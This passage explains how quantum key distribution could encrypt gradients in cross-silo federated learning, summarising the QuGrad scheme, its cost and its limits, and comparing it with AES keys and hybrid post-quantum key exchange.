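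Hardware that proves its identity with a built-in key may be harder to upgrade. *Push to Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (gHale, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that operators may have to replace some equipment because they can't easily change its built-in cryptography. NVIDIA fuses each GPU's attestation key into the chip, so the warning could apply to GPUs that sign their attestation reports using elliptic-curve cryptography.

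### Quantum keys for gradients

Quantum key distribution lets two sites create a shared key by exchanging single particles of light instead of relying on public-key mathematics. Anyone who measures the particles in transit disturbs them, which the sites can detect. The sites can then use the key as a one-time pad, which XORs each bit of the message with a fresh key bit. Even unlimited computing power can't break a one-time pad, but the key has to be as long as the message.

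Wang, Zhao and colleagues explain in *Combating Deep Leakage from Gradients in Cross-Silo Federated Learning with QKD* why this is impractical for gradients. A pair of commercial devices costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and produces tens of kilobits of key per second. The best laboratory systems produce a few megabits per second. At 5 megabits per second, making enough key for one gradient of the 70-billion-parameter model, stored in 32-bit numbers, would take more than five days.

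Their system, QuGrad, uses one key bit for each 32-bit number, which would cut the wait to about four hours. The sender changes an unpredictable number of bits in each value, so that the encrypted gradient points in an unrelated direction. In tests, this cut one measure of similarity between reconstructed and original images by up to 89% compared with the best earlier defences, which add noise. Encrypting only the sign of each value was less effective. In one case, an attacker using an image generator still recovered a crab-like animal from the gradient of a crab photograph.

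QuGrad is no longer a one-time pad, because one key bit can't perfectly hide 32 bits of data. The server also sends the new model back unencrypted. Wang and colleagues argue that an attacker couldn't tell which site a reconstructed example came from, but an eavesdropper would still get the weights, and could subtract one round's model from the next to estimate the combined update. Encrypting the returned model too would require more key material.

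More simply, the sites could use the quantum devices only to supply AES keys. At 50 kilobits per second, a 256-bit key takes about 5 milliseconds, and it could encrypt both the updates and the model. The sites would lose the one-time pad's perfect secrecy, but a later break of X25519 or ML-KEM wouldn't expose the keys. For most hospitals, a hybrid key exchange is far cheaper because it needs only a software update.
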